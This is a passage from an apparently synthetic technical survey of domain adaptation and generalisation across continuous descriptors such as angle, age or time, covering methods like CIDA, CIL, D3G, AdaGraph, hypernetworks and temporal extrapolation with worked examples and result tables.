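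These results are all for domain adaptation. CIDA had unlabelled images at every target angle and unlabelled recordings from the older patients, so its scores do not show how well it would do in a domain known only by its descriptor. Cai and colleagues later adapted it as a baseline for that harder task. CIDA also needs the descriptor to have been recorded. *Reinforced Domain Selection for Continuous Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where it has not been. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose a path of intermediate domains between source and target, and computes the reward from distances between learned representations of the domains.

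### Too few examples at each value

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, proposed a method (CIL) that needs no target data. Like IRM, CIL looks for features φ(x) such that, once they are known, the descriptor z provides no further information about the label y. For example, it can use a leaf shape that is more common in wet regions, as long as that shape indicates the same crop everywhere.

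IRM and V-REx look for stable features by comparing how well a predictor does in each domain. With a continuous descriptor, there may be only one or a few examples at each value, which makes the comparison unreliable. If the risk of a predictor that uses a misleading feature varies across domains with a standard deviation of 0.1, V-REx should penalise a variance of 0.01. But if the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance adds 0.25/m to the variance of the measured risks, where m is the number of examples per domain. This is only 0.00025 for m = 1,000, but 0.025 for m = 10, which is more than the variance V-REx is meant to detect. V-REx may then penalise a stable feature more than a misleading one because the stable feature's losses are noisier.

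Lin and colleagues prove that V-REx can favour the misleading feature with a probability of at least one quarter when there are many domains with little data in each. In their theorem, this can happen once the number of domains reaches a multiple of √n, where n is the total number of examples, but their formula for the noise implies a multiple of n. With either threshold, V-REx is unreliable when each domain has only a handful of examples.

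They confirmed the problem on Colored MNIST by splitting its two training domains into ever smaller ones while keeping the total at 50,000 images. With 1,024 domains of about 50 images each, IRM scored 50.4% and V-REx 51.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%, while CIL scored 67.2%. The link between colour and label changed only once along the scale, so this experiment tested the effect of many small domains, not of smooth change.

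Merging neighbouring domains reduces the noise, but the result can depend heavily on how the developer divides the range. On one of Lin and colleagues' synthetic datasets, IRM scored 55.4% with four groups, 39.4% with five and 25.9% with a hundred. Developers still use the approach because their data lack natural groups. *RiskTraf* (2026), a traffic-forecasting method, sorts past speed and road occupancy into ordered environments and then applies a penalty like that of V-REx.

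### Predicting the descriptor with and without the label

CIL avoids small groups by reversing the direction of prediction. There may be few examples per descriptor value, but there are usually many per class. The method therefore trains two regressors to estimate the descriptor. One, h, uses only the features. The other, g, also uses the true label. If the label is independent of z given the features, g has no advantage over h. The objective adds any advantage to the prediction loss of the classifier w:

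min over φ, w, h, max over g: E[ℓ(w(φ(x)), y)] + λ{E[(h(φ(x)) − z)²] − E[(g(φ(x), y) − z)²]}.

An example adapted from the paper shows how the penalty works with two equally common domains, z = 1 and z = 2. The shape of an object agrees with its label 80% of the time in both domains. Its colour always agrees with the label in domain 1 but only half the time in domain 2. Colour alone doesn't distinguish the domains, so h, which uses only colour, has a squared error of 0.25. But g also uses the label, and when colour and label disagree, the domain must be 2. This lowers g's average squared error to 0.167. The penalty for using colour is the difference, 0.083. The penalty for using shape is zero, because adding the label gives no more information about the domain.

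The penalty has the same limitation as plain CIDA. Lin and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the mean of z, given the features, is the same for every label. Suppose a server traffic pattern indicates high load in the early morning and late evening, and low load at midday. The mean time is midday for both labels, so the pattern could count as invariant even though its meaning reverses during the day. IRM also checks a mean, that of the label given the features. Patel (2026) notes in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that this is strictly weaker than full independence.

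Lin and colleagues also bound the gap between the objective value reached on a finite sample and the best possible value. The bound depends on the total number of examples, not the number per domain. However, the proof assumes that the objective is convex in some parameters and concave in others, which is not generally true of neural networks.

The results on real data favoured CIL. The tasks were to predict whether a house costs more than the average for its year, whether an insurance claim is fraudulent, and whether a cloud server's processor load exceeds 13%.

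| Task | Training range | Test range | ERM | Best of the other methods | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Built 1900–1950 | Built after 1950, up to 2000 | 73.9% | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| Insurance fraud | Customers aged 19–49 | Aged 50–64 | 72.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Processor load | All other hours | 10:00–15:00 | 57.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |

The first two tasks require extrapolation. In the third, the test hours lie between training hours, which shows that accuracy can drop sharply even in interpolation. CIL's gain on this task came with lower accuracy on the training hours, 81.3% compared with 90.0% for ERM. On insurance fraud, CIL led the next best method, V-REx with two age groups, by only 0.6 points. On yearbook photographs, with training data from 1930 to 1970 and test data from later years, CIL reached 71.2% in the worst test period, about 1.5 points above the previous best.

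On coloured digits with a thousand domains, where the link between colour and label changed gradually, CIL scored 57.2% and 59.5% in two versions of the task. ERM scored 13.5% and 16.1%, because it relied on colour and the link had reversed. But a model using only the digit's shape could score 75%, and CIL's results varied between runs by 7 to 9 points, so CIL seems to have only partly learned the invariant features.

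*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) creates environments from a single dataset by weighting some examples more than others, instead of using recorded environments. A predictor counts as invariant exactly when its risk stays the same under every reweighting that depends on its own predictions. The weights depend only on x, so P(Y|X) stays fixed. This means the method can simulate covariate shift but cannot detect differences in the labelling rule between real domains.

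### Aligned features with the wrong labels

Methods that align feature distributions, including CIDA, face a more basic objection. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which alignment destroys a perfect classifier. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. Classifying inputs between −½ and 1½ as positive produces no errors in either domain.

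Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the positive points are in the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier is therefore right about each point in exactly one of the two domains, so its source and target error rates add up to 100%, and reducing the source error increases the target error.

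Label shift makes errors unavoidable even without such a mismatch. With perfectly aligned features, a shared predictor must label the same share of both regions as trees, so for the regions with 35% and 59% tree cover its two error rates add up to at least 24 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound for two classes,

error_S + error_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_F)²,

where d_Y is the distance between the label distributions of source and target, d_F is the distance between their feature distributions, and d_Y is at least as large as d_F. (The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1.) The bound is loose: for the tree example with perfect alignment it gives about 2 points. But it holds for any algorithm, even one with a different encoder for each domain. CIDA therefore does not escape it by giving the descriptor to its encoder.

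The objection matters less for rotated digits, since turning an image does not change how common each digit is. It matters more for sleep data if, for example, deep sleep is rarer among older patients. Zhao and colleagues saw results consistent with the objection when they trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

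*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) instead proposes aligning the features separately within each class. Different shares of trees in the two regions then do no harm, as long as the features of trees are similar in both. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) applies this idea to a continuous variable Z without dividing it into groups. Its toy example has two inputs, X₁ = Z + noise and X₂ = Y − Z + noise. X₁ predicts Y only when Z and Y are correlated. In the sum X₁ + X₂, Z cancels out and leaves Y plus noise, so the sum is a reliable feature whatever that correlation is.

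Features are harder to align within classes in the target domain, where labels are missing. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes that features that match within each class across all the source domains may not match in the target. It studies methods that use a few labelled target examples to fine-tune models from several starting points.

CIL avoids Zhao and colleagues' lower bound because it allows the distribution of features to change, but it still has difficulty with label shift. If trees look the same everywhere but become more common, an ambiguous patch of green is more likely to be a tree. The label then depends on the descriptor even given the features, so only features that identify trees almost perfectly can satisfy CIL's condition.

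Alignment may also be unnecessary. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that alignment is too strict a requirement when the domains overlap, and gives examples in which ERM on source data alone does better. Encoders that map different inputs to the same representation can also lose information about the label, and the developer cannot measure the resulting error without target labels.

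### How many domains invariance needs

Searching for stable relations to the label has a different weakness, because an unstable feature can look stable if there are too few training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with some invariant features and d unstable ones. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each of N training domains, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if N > d, but also relies on unstable features if N ≤ d and the domains are not redundant.

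An example with two unstable features and two domains shows why. For positive examples, the two features average (2, 1) in the first domain and (1, 3) in the second. For negative examples the signs are reversed, and every feature has a variance of 1. Each feature alone is related to the label differently in the two domains. But twice the first feature plus the second averages 5 for positive examples in both domains, and −5 for negative ones. The same classifier is optimal for this combination in both domains, with an error of 1.3%, so the combination satisfies IRM's condition. In a new domain with averages of (−1, 1) for positive examples, the combination averages −1 for them, and the classifier is wrong 67% of the time. Training on this third domain as well would have shown that the combination is unstable.

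A continuous descriptor provides a very large number of domains (the processor data has 1,440, one for each minute of the day), but this may not solve the problem because smooth variation makes domains redundant. If the averages of the unstable features move along a straight line as z changes, a combination of those features that has the same average at two points on the line has the same average at all of them. A thousand domains on the line then rule out no more combinations than two do. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such arrangements because domains drawn at random almost never form one, but domains along a smooth path can. A combination that is not ruled out stays reliable for new domains on the same line but fails when the pattern of change itself changes.

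For non-linear models, their result is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses invariant features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, but it can be wrong on nearly every example in a distant domain where the unstable features reverse their relation to the label. This proves that such predictors exist, but not that training will find them. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is safe only when the training domains cover nearly all the possibilities, in which case ERM should do about as well. A bound in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) has a similar form. The error in a new environment is at most the worst training error, plus a term proportional to the distance from the nearest training environment, plus an allowance for limited data.

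Patel examines what can be learned from invariance when the inputs are separate, known variables. If the domains differ enough, the sets of variables with a stable relation to the label are exactly those that include all its direct causes and none of its effects. For this to hold, the relation between each effect and the label must vary across domains, and so must the relation between the label and any set that omits a direct cause. Either condition can fail without the other. For instance, a symptom that follows a disease in the same way in every training hospital will appear invariant, even if treatment at another hospital suppresses it.

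Invariance is also hard to test. Two natural tests wrongly rejected invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. Comparing environments is also meaningful only for inputs that occur in all of them. Neighbouring domains on a continuous scale usually have overlapping inputs, but the two ends of the scale may not.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) offers a practical compromise for linear models. It treats a set of possibly invariant models as candidates and adapts using some labelled target data, so it relies less on strict causal assumptions.

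### Keeping the descriptor in the model

Some recent methods drop the invariance requirement where the environment itself affects the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) models this effect explicitly, with the aim of learning features that predict well on average over environments. This is a weaker goal than predicting well in every environment, but it is attainable when no feature has a fixed relation to the label.

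Removing all traces of a descriptor can be a mistake even when it has only a separate, additive effect on the outcome. Suppose that a scan shows tissue damage, that damage impairs memory, and that older patients have more of it. A model whose predictions must be unrelated to age cannot reflect the real difference in damage between old and young patients. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that adversarial training has this defect, because it approximates the effect of the input minus the part that varies with the descriptor. Subtracting the descriptor's influence after training is worse, since some of the original bias remains. The paper recommends including the descriptor as a control variable so that the model can estimate its effect separately from the input's.

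## Giving the descriptor to the model

When the labelling rule changes with the descriptor z, a model needs z at prediction time as well as during training. The simplest method appends z to the inputs. More structured methods use z to choose between models, mix the models' predictions or generate a model's parameters. These methods differ in how much of the model z can change and in how they generalise from the training domains to a new value of z.

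### The descriptor as an extra input

The developer appends the descriptor zᵢ to every example from domain i and trains a single network f(x, z) on the pooled data. For an unseen domain, the developer uses that domain's descriptor, z*, as the input z. In crop mapping, the network would receive each image along with the rainfall of the region it came from.

The first layer of such a network computes Ax + Cz + b, where x is the original input, z is the descriptor, and A, C and b are learned. Since z is the same for all examples from a domain, Cz + b is a constant that depends only on the domain. The descriptor therefore shifts the output of each unit but doesn't change the weights A on x. A linear classifier has only this layer, so the extra input could not rotate the line in the earlier example. A deeper network can turn these shifts into more complicated effects, but it has to learn them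 from only one value of z per training domain.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, give an example where giving the descriptor to the model fails. In each domain, positive points cluster around a random centre and negative points around the opposite point. The descriptor is the angle of the positive centre. After training on five domains of 100 points each, ERM with the angle as an extra input classified 44.0% of points correctly in five unseen domains, which is worse than guessing.

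### The model of the nearest domain

Another simple method is to train one model on all the data, fine-tune a copy on each training domain, and use the copy for the domain whose descriptor is closest to z*. In the turning-line example, using the nearest line cut the average error from 25% to 2.8%. The method suits densely spaced training domains. When they are far apart, the nearest one may be quite different from the target, and the method doesn't use any trend in the other domains to correct for this.

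With several descriptors, which domain is nearest can depend on the units. Suppose the target has 800 mm of rain and a mean temperature of 20°C, and the developer has data from a cool region (790 mm, 5°C) and a warm one (850 mm, 20°C). With rain in millimetres, the cool region is nearer, at a distance of 18 compared with 50. With rain in metres, the warm region is nearer, at 0.05 compared with 15. If each descriptor is divided by its spread, the units no longer matter, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each descriptor.

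A softer version fine-tunes one model for the target on all the training data, giving more weight to examples from similar domains. This uses more data but requires new training for every target.

### Mixing predictors by similarity

D3G, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, keeps a predictor for each training domain and mixes their outputs. All domains share a network e(x) that extracts features, and each training domain d has its own final layer, or head, h_d. For an unseen domain t the prediction is

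ŷ = Σ a_dt h_d(e(x)) / Σ a_dt,

where a_dt is the similarity between d and t. If one head predicts 10 with a weight of 3 and another predicts 20 with a weight of 1, the result is 12.5.

D3G trains each head to reduce error on its own domain and adds a second loss that imitates the test situation. For each training example, it leaves out the head for that example's domain, averages the other heads' predictions weighted by domain similarity, and compares the result with the true label. Each head therefore also learns from examples in similar domains, which helps when its own domain has little data.

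The similarity combines a fixed part, such as whether two countries are neighbours, with a part that a small network learns from the descriptors. For example, Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but its residential buildings look more European, and the learned part weakened its links to those two countries.

The table compares D3G with simpler methods on classifying land use from satellite images and predicting whether a molecule binds to a protein. The land-use figures are accuracies in the worst region. The binding figures are the probability that the model ranks a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one. ERM received the descriptor as an extra input.

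| Method | Land use, Asia | Land use, worldwide | Binding, 140 proteins | Binding, 121 proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.1% | 34.9% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by similarity | 27.0% | 36.4% | 76.3% | 74.3% |
| Heads mixed equally | 26.9% | 35.3% | 76.2% | 73.4% |
| Heads mixed by fixed similarity | 27.4% | 39.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| D3G (fixed and learned similarity) | 28.1% | 39.5% | 78.7% | 77.2% |

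For worldwide land use, nearly all the gain comes from information about which regions are neighbours. For protein binding, between a quarter and a half of the gain over ERM remains when the heads have equal weights, so that part comes from having several heads and not from the descriptor. The gain in Asia is smaller than the variation between ERM runs. Learned similarity without the fixed part scored only 21.2% there, probably because eight training countries are too few to learn from.

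On the two-cluster example, D3G scored 77.5%, but it still failed in test domains that had no training domain nearby. Yao and colleagues prove a bound that shows why. Up to constant factors, the excess risk in a new domain is at most

B + √(C / (n N Bʳ)),

where B is the distance within which domains count as similar, N is the number of training domains, n is the smallest number of examples in any of them, r is the number of dimensions of the descriptor and C measures the complexity of the heads. A larger B brings in less similar domains, while a smaller B leaves fewer heads to average. Roughly N·Bʳ domains lie within reach. With 1,000 domains and B = 0.1, this is about 100 for one descriptor but only about one for three. The proof assumes that the descriptors are evenly spread and that similar descriptors imply similar heads.

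A weighted average also cannot continue a trend beyond the training range. In an example from the same paper, the right prediction in domain d is d times a feature e, with d between 0 and 1 in training. Mixing all heads equally predicts e/2 everywhere, which leaves an average squared error of 1/12 however much data there is. Weighting by similarity removes this error within the training range. But in a domain with d = 1.5 and a feature value of 2, the right answer is 3, and no positively weighted average of the trained heads exceeds 2.

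### Adjusting the normalisation

*AdaGraph* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2019) mixes only the parameters of the normalisation layers, instead of predictions. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from each internal signal, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β. Each domain has its own μ, σ, γ and β, while all domains share the other parameters. For an unseen domain, AdaGraph averages each of these four values over the known domains, with weights that fall exponentially with the distance between each known domain's descriptor and the new one.

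AdaGraph needs labels from only one domain. In that domain, training reduces the prediction error. In the others, training sets μ and σ from the unlabelled images and adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more confident. This makes AdaGraph suitable for changes in P(X), such as darker images or newer car designs. If P(Y|X) changes too, the model can become confident in the wrong labels, as can happen in test-time adaptation.

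Suppose the mean of a signal is 10, 20 and 40 in domains with descriptors 1, 2 and 4. At z = 3, the exponential weights give a mean of 26.9, while a straight line through the three values gives 30. At z = 6, the weights give 36.5 and the line gives 60. AdaGraph's averages therefore have the same weakness as D3G's beyond the training range.

When Yao and colleagues tested AdaGraph on the datasets in the table above, it performed about as well as ERM, scoring 35.4% on worldwide land use and 74.0% on the larger set of proteins. Every training domain had labels, so the comparison did not test the case AdaGraph was designed for.

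### Generating the weights

To continue a trend, a method has to learn how the parameters change with z. One way is to write the parameter field as

θ(z) = W·φ(z),

where φ(z) is an encoding of the descriptor as a list of numbers and W is a matrix with one row for each parameter of the model. Training fits W to all the domains together. For an unseen domain, the developer computes φ(z*) and multiplies it by W, without any retraining.

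Yang and Hospedales (2014) developed this approach for what they call semantic descriptors in *A Unified Perspective on Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Learning*. They gave the name "zero-shot domain adaptation" to the task of building a model for an unseen domain from its descriptor. Continuous domain generalisation is the same task, except that their descriptors were categories, so the domains did not vary smoothly. They left continuous descriptors to future work.

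For a linear model, the prediction is xᵀWφ(z), so the descriptor can change the weight of every input. What the model can learn then depends on φ:

- If φ(z) has one entry per domain, which is 1 for that domain and 0 for the others, every domain gets its own independent model and W contains no information about unseen ones.
- Adding an entry that is always 1 gives all domains a shared model plus an individual correction. An unseen domain then gets only the shared part.
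- If φ(z) = (1, z), each parameter changes along a straight line as z changes.
- For the turning line, φ(z) could contain the cosine and sine of the angle, which is enough to generate the coefficients exactly.

### A combination never seen

A model of this form can make predictions for new combinations of familiar factors. Yang and Hospedales (2016), in *Unifying Multi-Domain Multi-Task Learning*, used a surveillance camera whose images may or may not contain cars. The descriptor has four entries, for day, night, weekday and weekend, of which two are 1 and two are 0. W has one column for each condition, and the model for a domain is the sum of the columns for its two conditions.

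Suppose the classifier has two inputs, one for shadows under objects and one for pairs of bright lights, and training gives these weights:

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Day | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Night | (1, 4) | no data |

In W, the change from day to night is the same on weekdays and at weekends. The missing weights are therefore

θ(night, weekend) = θ(night, weekday) + θ(day, weekend) − θ(day, weekday) = (1, 4) + (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (2, 4).

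The same calculation works for continuous descriptors with φ(z) = (1, z₁, z₂). For example, a developer with data from a hot, dry region, a cool, wet region and a cool, dry region can use it for a hot, wet region. The calculation fails if the factors interact. If weekends change the traffic only by day, the correct weights are (1, 4), and the prediction is wrong by the weekend effect. Adding an entry z₁z₂ to φ can represent the interaction, but the three observed domains then no longer determine W.

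When each of the four camera domains was held out in turn, the model given the descriptor had an average error of 9.72%, compared with 12.04% for a pooled model. Yang and Hospedales also classified people as male or female from the way they walk, with 33 combinations of viewing angle and clothing or bag. The error was 3.01% for the pooled model and 2.19% for the model given the descriptor. The pooled models did not receive the descriptor, so the gains may be partly due to having it at all.

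Their earlier experiments provide a fairer test, because the pooled linear model received the descriptor as an extra input. The task was to distinguish music from speech in recordings that were clean or had live-hall effects, smartphone effects, or both. The average error on held-out domains was 19.1% with generated weights and 24.6% with the extra input, which works out to 49 errors instead of 63 in 256 cases. Generated weights did worse only when the models were tested on clean recordings after training only on noisy ones. For exam results at 23 schools, the typical error fell only from 10.35 to 10.19 marks.

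### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network. If its last layer is linear, that layer's weights are W and the layers before it compute φ(z). The formula is the same as above, except that the hypernetwork learns φ from data instead of using one the developer chose.

This makes hypernetworks more flexible but creates two problems. One is the size of W, which has 100 million entries for a model with a million parameters and an encoding of 100 numbers. Yang and Hospedales reduce this by writing W as a product of two smaller matrices, which have about 10 million entries in total if the inner dimension is 10. Other methods generate only a small part of the model's parameters.

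The other problem is that there are few training domains. A flexible hypernetwork can produce good parameters at every training domain's descriptor but poor ones at descriptors in between.

### Physical constants as descriptors

In physical systems, the descriptor is often a known constant such as a mass or a friction angle, and we can expect its effect to be regular because of the laws of physics. Researchers have therefore built models of motion that cover whole families of systems, such as Kirchmeyer and colleagues' (2022) context-informed dynamics model (CoDA). In *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators*, Manoharan, Iqbal and Kumar (2025) object that such methods typically train from scratch on data from many systems, which takes a lot of computation when each system has thousands of particles.

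Manoharan and colleagues start from a simulator trained on a single granular material with a friction angle of 30°. The simulator is a graph neural network in which each particle is a node and exchanges information with its neighbours in each of ten steps. When they fine-tuned it for other materials, about 6% of the parameters accounted for nearly 85% of the total change, and adjusting a single step worked almost as well as adjusting all of them. They attribute this to friction acting locally between particles and the early steps handling local contacts.

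Their method therefore leaves most of the network unchanged and modifies the signals h in the early steps:

h → γ·h + β.

Small networks compute γ and β from the material constant and the current signals. The scaling and shifting are the same as in AdaGraph, but the values come from a learned function instead of an average over known domains. The values also depend on the material's state, because its response depends on the stress it is under as well as on its constants.

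The training angles were 20°, 25°, 35° and 40°, with 12 short simulations of a collapsing column for each. The tests covered interpolation at 22.5° and 37.5° and extrapolation at 17.5° and 42.5°, with 15 simulations per angle. The error at all the unseen angles was comparable to that of models fine-tuned for each angle. For cohesion, or stickiness, the training values were 0.5 to 1.25 kPa, and the method had to modify five steps instead of one. Accuracy fell outside that range, at 0.375 and 1.375 kPa, but the error was still almost ten times smaller than the original simulator's.

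Fitting the modification took 2.65 hours, compared with 193 hours for training the original simulator. It also needed fewer simulations, and a full-length simulation takes about 104 minutes on 56 processor cores. An earlier simulator with the material constant as an extra input used 60 simulations per friction angle.

However, Manoharan and colleagues found that their extra-input baseline, trained on all the angles, reached errors of the same order of magnitude. But its error fluctuated during training at high learning rates, and low rates made training slower and the result less accurate. The experiments therefore show a saving in data and effort more clearly than a gain in accuracy. They also varied only one constant at a time and went only slightly beyond the training range.

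Even in physics, a list of constants may be a poor descriptor. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that a heavier load and higher friction can both make a robot harder to accelerate. Two robots with very different constants may therefore need almost the same control. The list may also omit faults such as wear. The paper's method instead infers a description from the robot's recent movements, so it needs data from the new conditions.

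### Learning what a shift does

Another approach starts from the prediction for the nearest known domain and corrects it. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) illustrate this with a cannon in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*. The training shots have speeds of 30 to 60, and the target speed is 65. A model that takes speed as its input has not been trained on 65. But a model that takes a known shot and a shift in speed can use the shot at 60 and a shift of +5. The shot at 60 is in the training data, and so is the shift, for example between the shots at 40 and 45.

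Their method, the Relational Task Extrapolator, learns a function Ψ such that

f_z*(x) = Ψ(x, f_anchor, z* − z_anchor).

During training, the method takes pairs of known functions and learns a map Ψ that predicts one function in each pair, given the other and the difference between their descriptors. For a new function, it chooses the nearest known function as the anchor and applies Ψ. Extrapolation thus becomes combining a known anchor and a known difference in a new way.

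Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on five families of curves. For quadratic curves ax² + bx + c, a ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 in training and from 2.5 to 3.5 in testing. For waves on a sloping line, the slope ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 in training and from 0.3 to 0.4 in testing. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Family | True descriptor as input | Anchor and true shift | Anchor and inferred shift |
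|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 118,000 | 1,140 | 733 |
| Cubic | 3.24 | 0.96 | 1.53 |
| Sine wave on a slope | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| Triangular wave on a slope | 0.48 | 0.094 | 0.048 |
| Exponential | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.80 |

The models in the first two columns of results are both given the true descriptor, so comparing them shows the value of the anchor. The anchor reduces the squared error about a hundredfold for quadratic curves and three- to fivefold for cubic curves and waves, but not at all for exponential curves. This is probably because raising a by 1 adds x² to a quadratic curve whichever curve is the anchor, whereas the same change in the exponent adds more to a steep exponential curve than to a shallow one. The method's error bound depends on a related assumption, that the anchor and the shift combine in a nearly bilinear way.

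To predict further from the training range, the method applies several small shifts in a row, and errors accumulate. For cubic curves, the error was 4.83 after three steps and 32.26 after four, compared with 25.72 and 108.63 for an ordinary network. For exponential curves, the error after four steps was 391, compared with 464 for the ordinary network.

All the models also received a few labelled points from the target curve, so the results are not directly comparable to predictions from a descriptor alone. The method has yet to show similar gains on real data with continuous descriptors.

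### When an extra input is enough

Giving the model z as an extra input is a sensible default when the training domains cover the range of z closely and the target lies within that range. A flexible network can then learn the effect of z without a special design, as in the granular simulations. An extra input is also enough when z only raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount, since even a linear model can represent that.

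More structure is worthwhile when there are few domains, when the target combines familiar factors in a new way, or when it lies outside the training range. How much it helps depends on how well it matches the real effect of z. In the turning-line example, suppose a developer has exact lines for only 0° and 20° and needs the line for 90°. Using the nearest line misclassifies 39% of the points. Generating the coefficients with φ(z) = (1, z) reduces this to 14%, because the coefficients at least move in the right direction. Using the cosine and sine of the angle reduces it to zero. At 180°, the cosine and sine remain exact, but φ(z) = (1, z) misclassifies 55% of the points.

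Developers seldom know the right form in advance. They can hold out some training domains and check whether a structured method does better on them than giving the model the descriptor as an extra input, but the held-out domains should resemble the intended use. For example, holding out 10° between 0° and 20° would hardly distinguish the straight-line form from the correct one, because both are almost exact at 10°.

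## Extrapolating a model along time

Time is the most readily available descriptor, since almost every dataset records the dates of its examples. Its values have an order, so a developer can look for a trend. But a model has to handle data from after its training period, so temporal domain generalisation always requires extrapolation. Averaging known models weighted by similarity, as D3G and AdaGraph do, cannot extend a trend beyond the last training domain.

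In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe a model that forecast flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence in 2013. Their benchmark has six tasks drawn from five datasets that drift more gradually. They trained 13 existing methods on the earlier years of each dataset and tested them on the later ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent, except for mortality, where it gives the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

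| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO | Fine-tuning in order of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
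| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Field of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 39.1 | 50.3 |

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO treated overlapping windows of time as domains and were used to find what stays the same across them. They clearly beat ERM only on mortality, where ERM's results varied by 9 points between runs. Fine-tuning comes from continual learning, which updates a model as new data arrive. It helped with research papers, probably because it favours recent years, but did much worse than ERM on land use and mortality. Yao and colleagues concluded that no existing approach was consistently more robust than ERM. None of the 13 methods was designed to predict how the data would continue to drift.

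### Gradient interpolation

Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, did try to predict it. They had in mind companies that retrain a model every few days and use it until the next retraining, so they aimed only at the near future. Their model F(x, t) receives the time t as an input, and t also changes the thresholds and slopes of its internal units. Such a network can fit every training time perfectly and still behave arbitrarily afterwards. Gradient interpolation (GI) therefore adds a second term to the loss:

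ℓ(F(x, t), y) + λ max over |δ| < Δ of ℓ(F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t, y).

The second term uses a first-order Taylor expansion to predict the label at time t from the model's output at a nearby time t − δ and the rate at which that output is changing. Suppose the output for an example is 2.0 at time 4 and rises by 0.5 per unit of time. The term then predicts 2.5 at time 5 and compares this with real labels from that time. Training picks the δ within the window Δ that gives the largest loss, so the slope has to be right over the whole window.

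A toy example with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label shows the effect. One feature agrees with the label 60% of the time at t = 0, and its agreement rises by 10 percentage points per step. Another agrees 60% of the time at every step. Each remaining feature agrees 99% of the time at a single step and is useless at all others. After training on t = 0, 1 and 2, ERM was right 99% of the time on the training data but only 49.5% of the time at t = 3, because it had relied on the short-lived features. GI reached 70.9%. Penalising any change over time gave 47.4%, and making features independent of time, as in CIDA, gave 50.5%. The rising feature alone would have been right 90% of the time at t = 3, so GI recovered only part of the trend.

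Much of GI's advantage on other data came from making the network depend on time. On electricity demand, the error was 23.0% for ERM, 18.5% for the time-dependent network without the extra term, and 16.9% with it. On Rotating 2-Moons, a standard test using two interlocking crescents of points that rotate over time, the errors were 22.4%, 4.1% and 3.5%.

### A network that outputs the next model

GI makes only some parts of the network depend on time. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) lets all the parameters change. Its method, DRAIN, uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step, it outputs a full set of parameters ω for the predictor. Training adjusts the recurrent network so that the predictor with these parameters predicts the labels of the current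 domain well. The parameters and the memory then become inputs to the next step. Running the recurrent network for one step after the last training domain gives a model for the future.

In probabilistic terms, the goal is the distribution of the next parameters given all the past data D:

P(ω_{T+1} | D) = ∫ P(ω_{T+1} | ω₁, …, ω_T, D) · P(ω₁, …, ω_T | D) dω₁ … dω_T.

The first factor describes how a sequence of models continues, and the second describes which past models fit the data. The first factor can be learned only if the drift follows a pattern, as Bai and colleagues assume.

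DRAIN moves forward in equal steps, so it is poorly suited to data collected at irregular intervals. It was also designed to predict only one step ahead. In later tests on rotating crescents, its decision boundary seemed to stop changing when it predicted several steps ahead.

### Continuous dynamics for irregular dates

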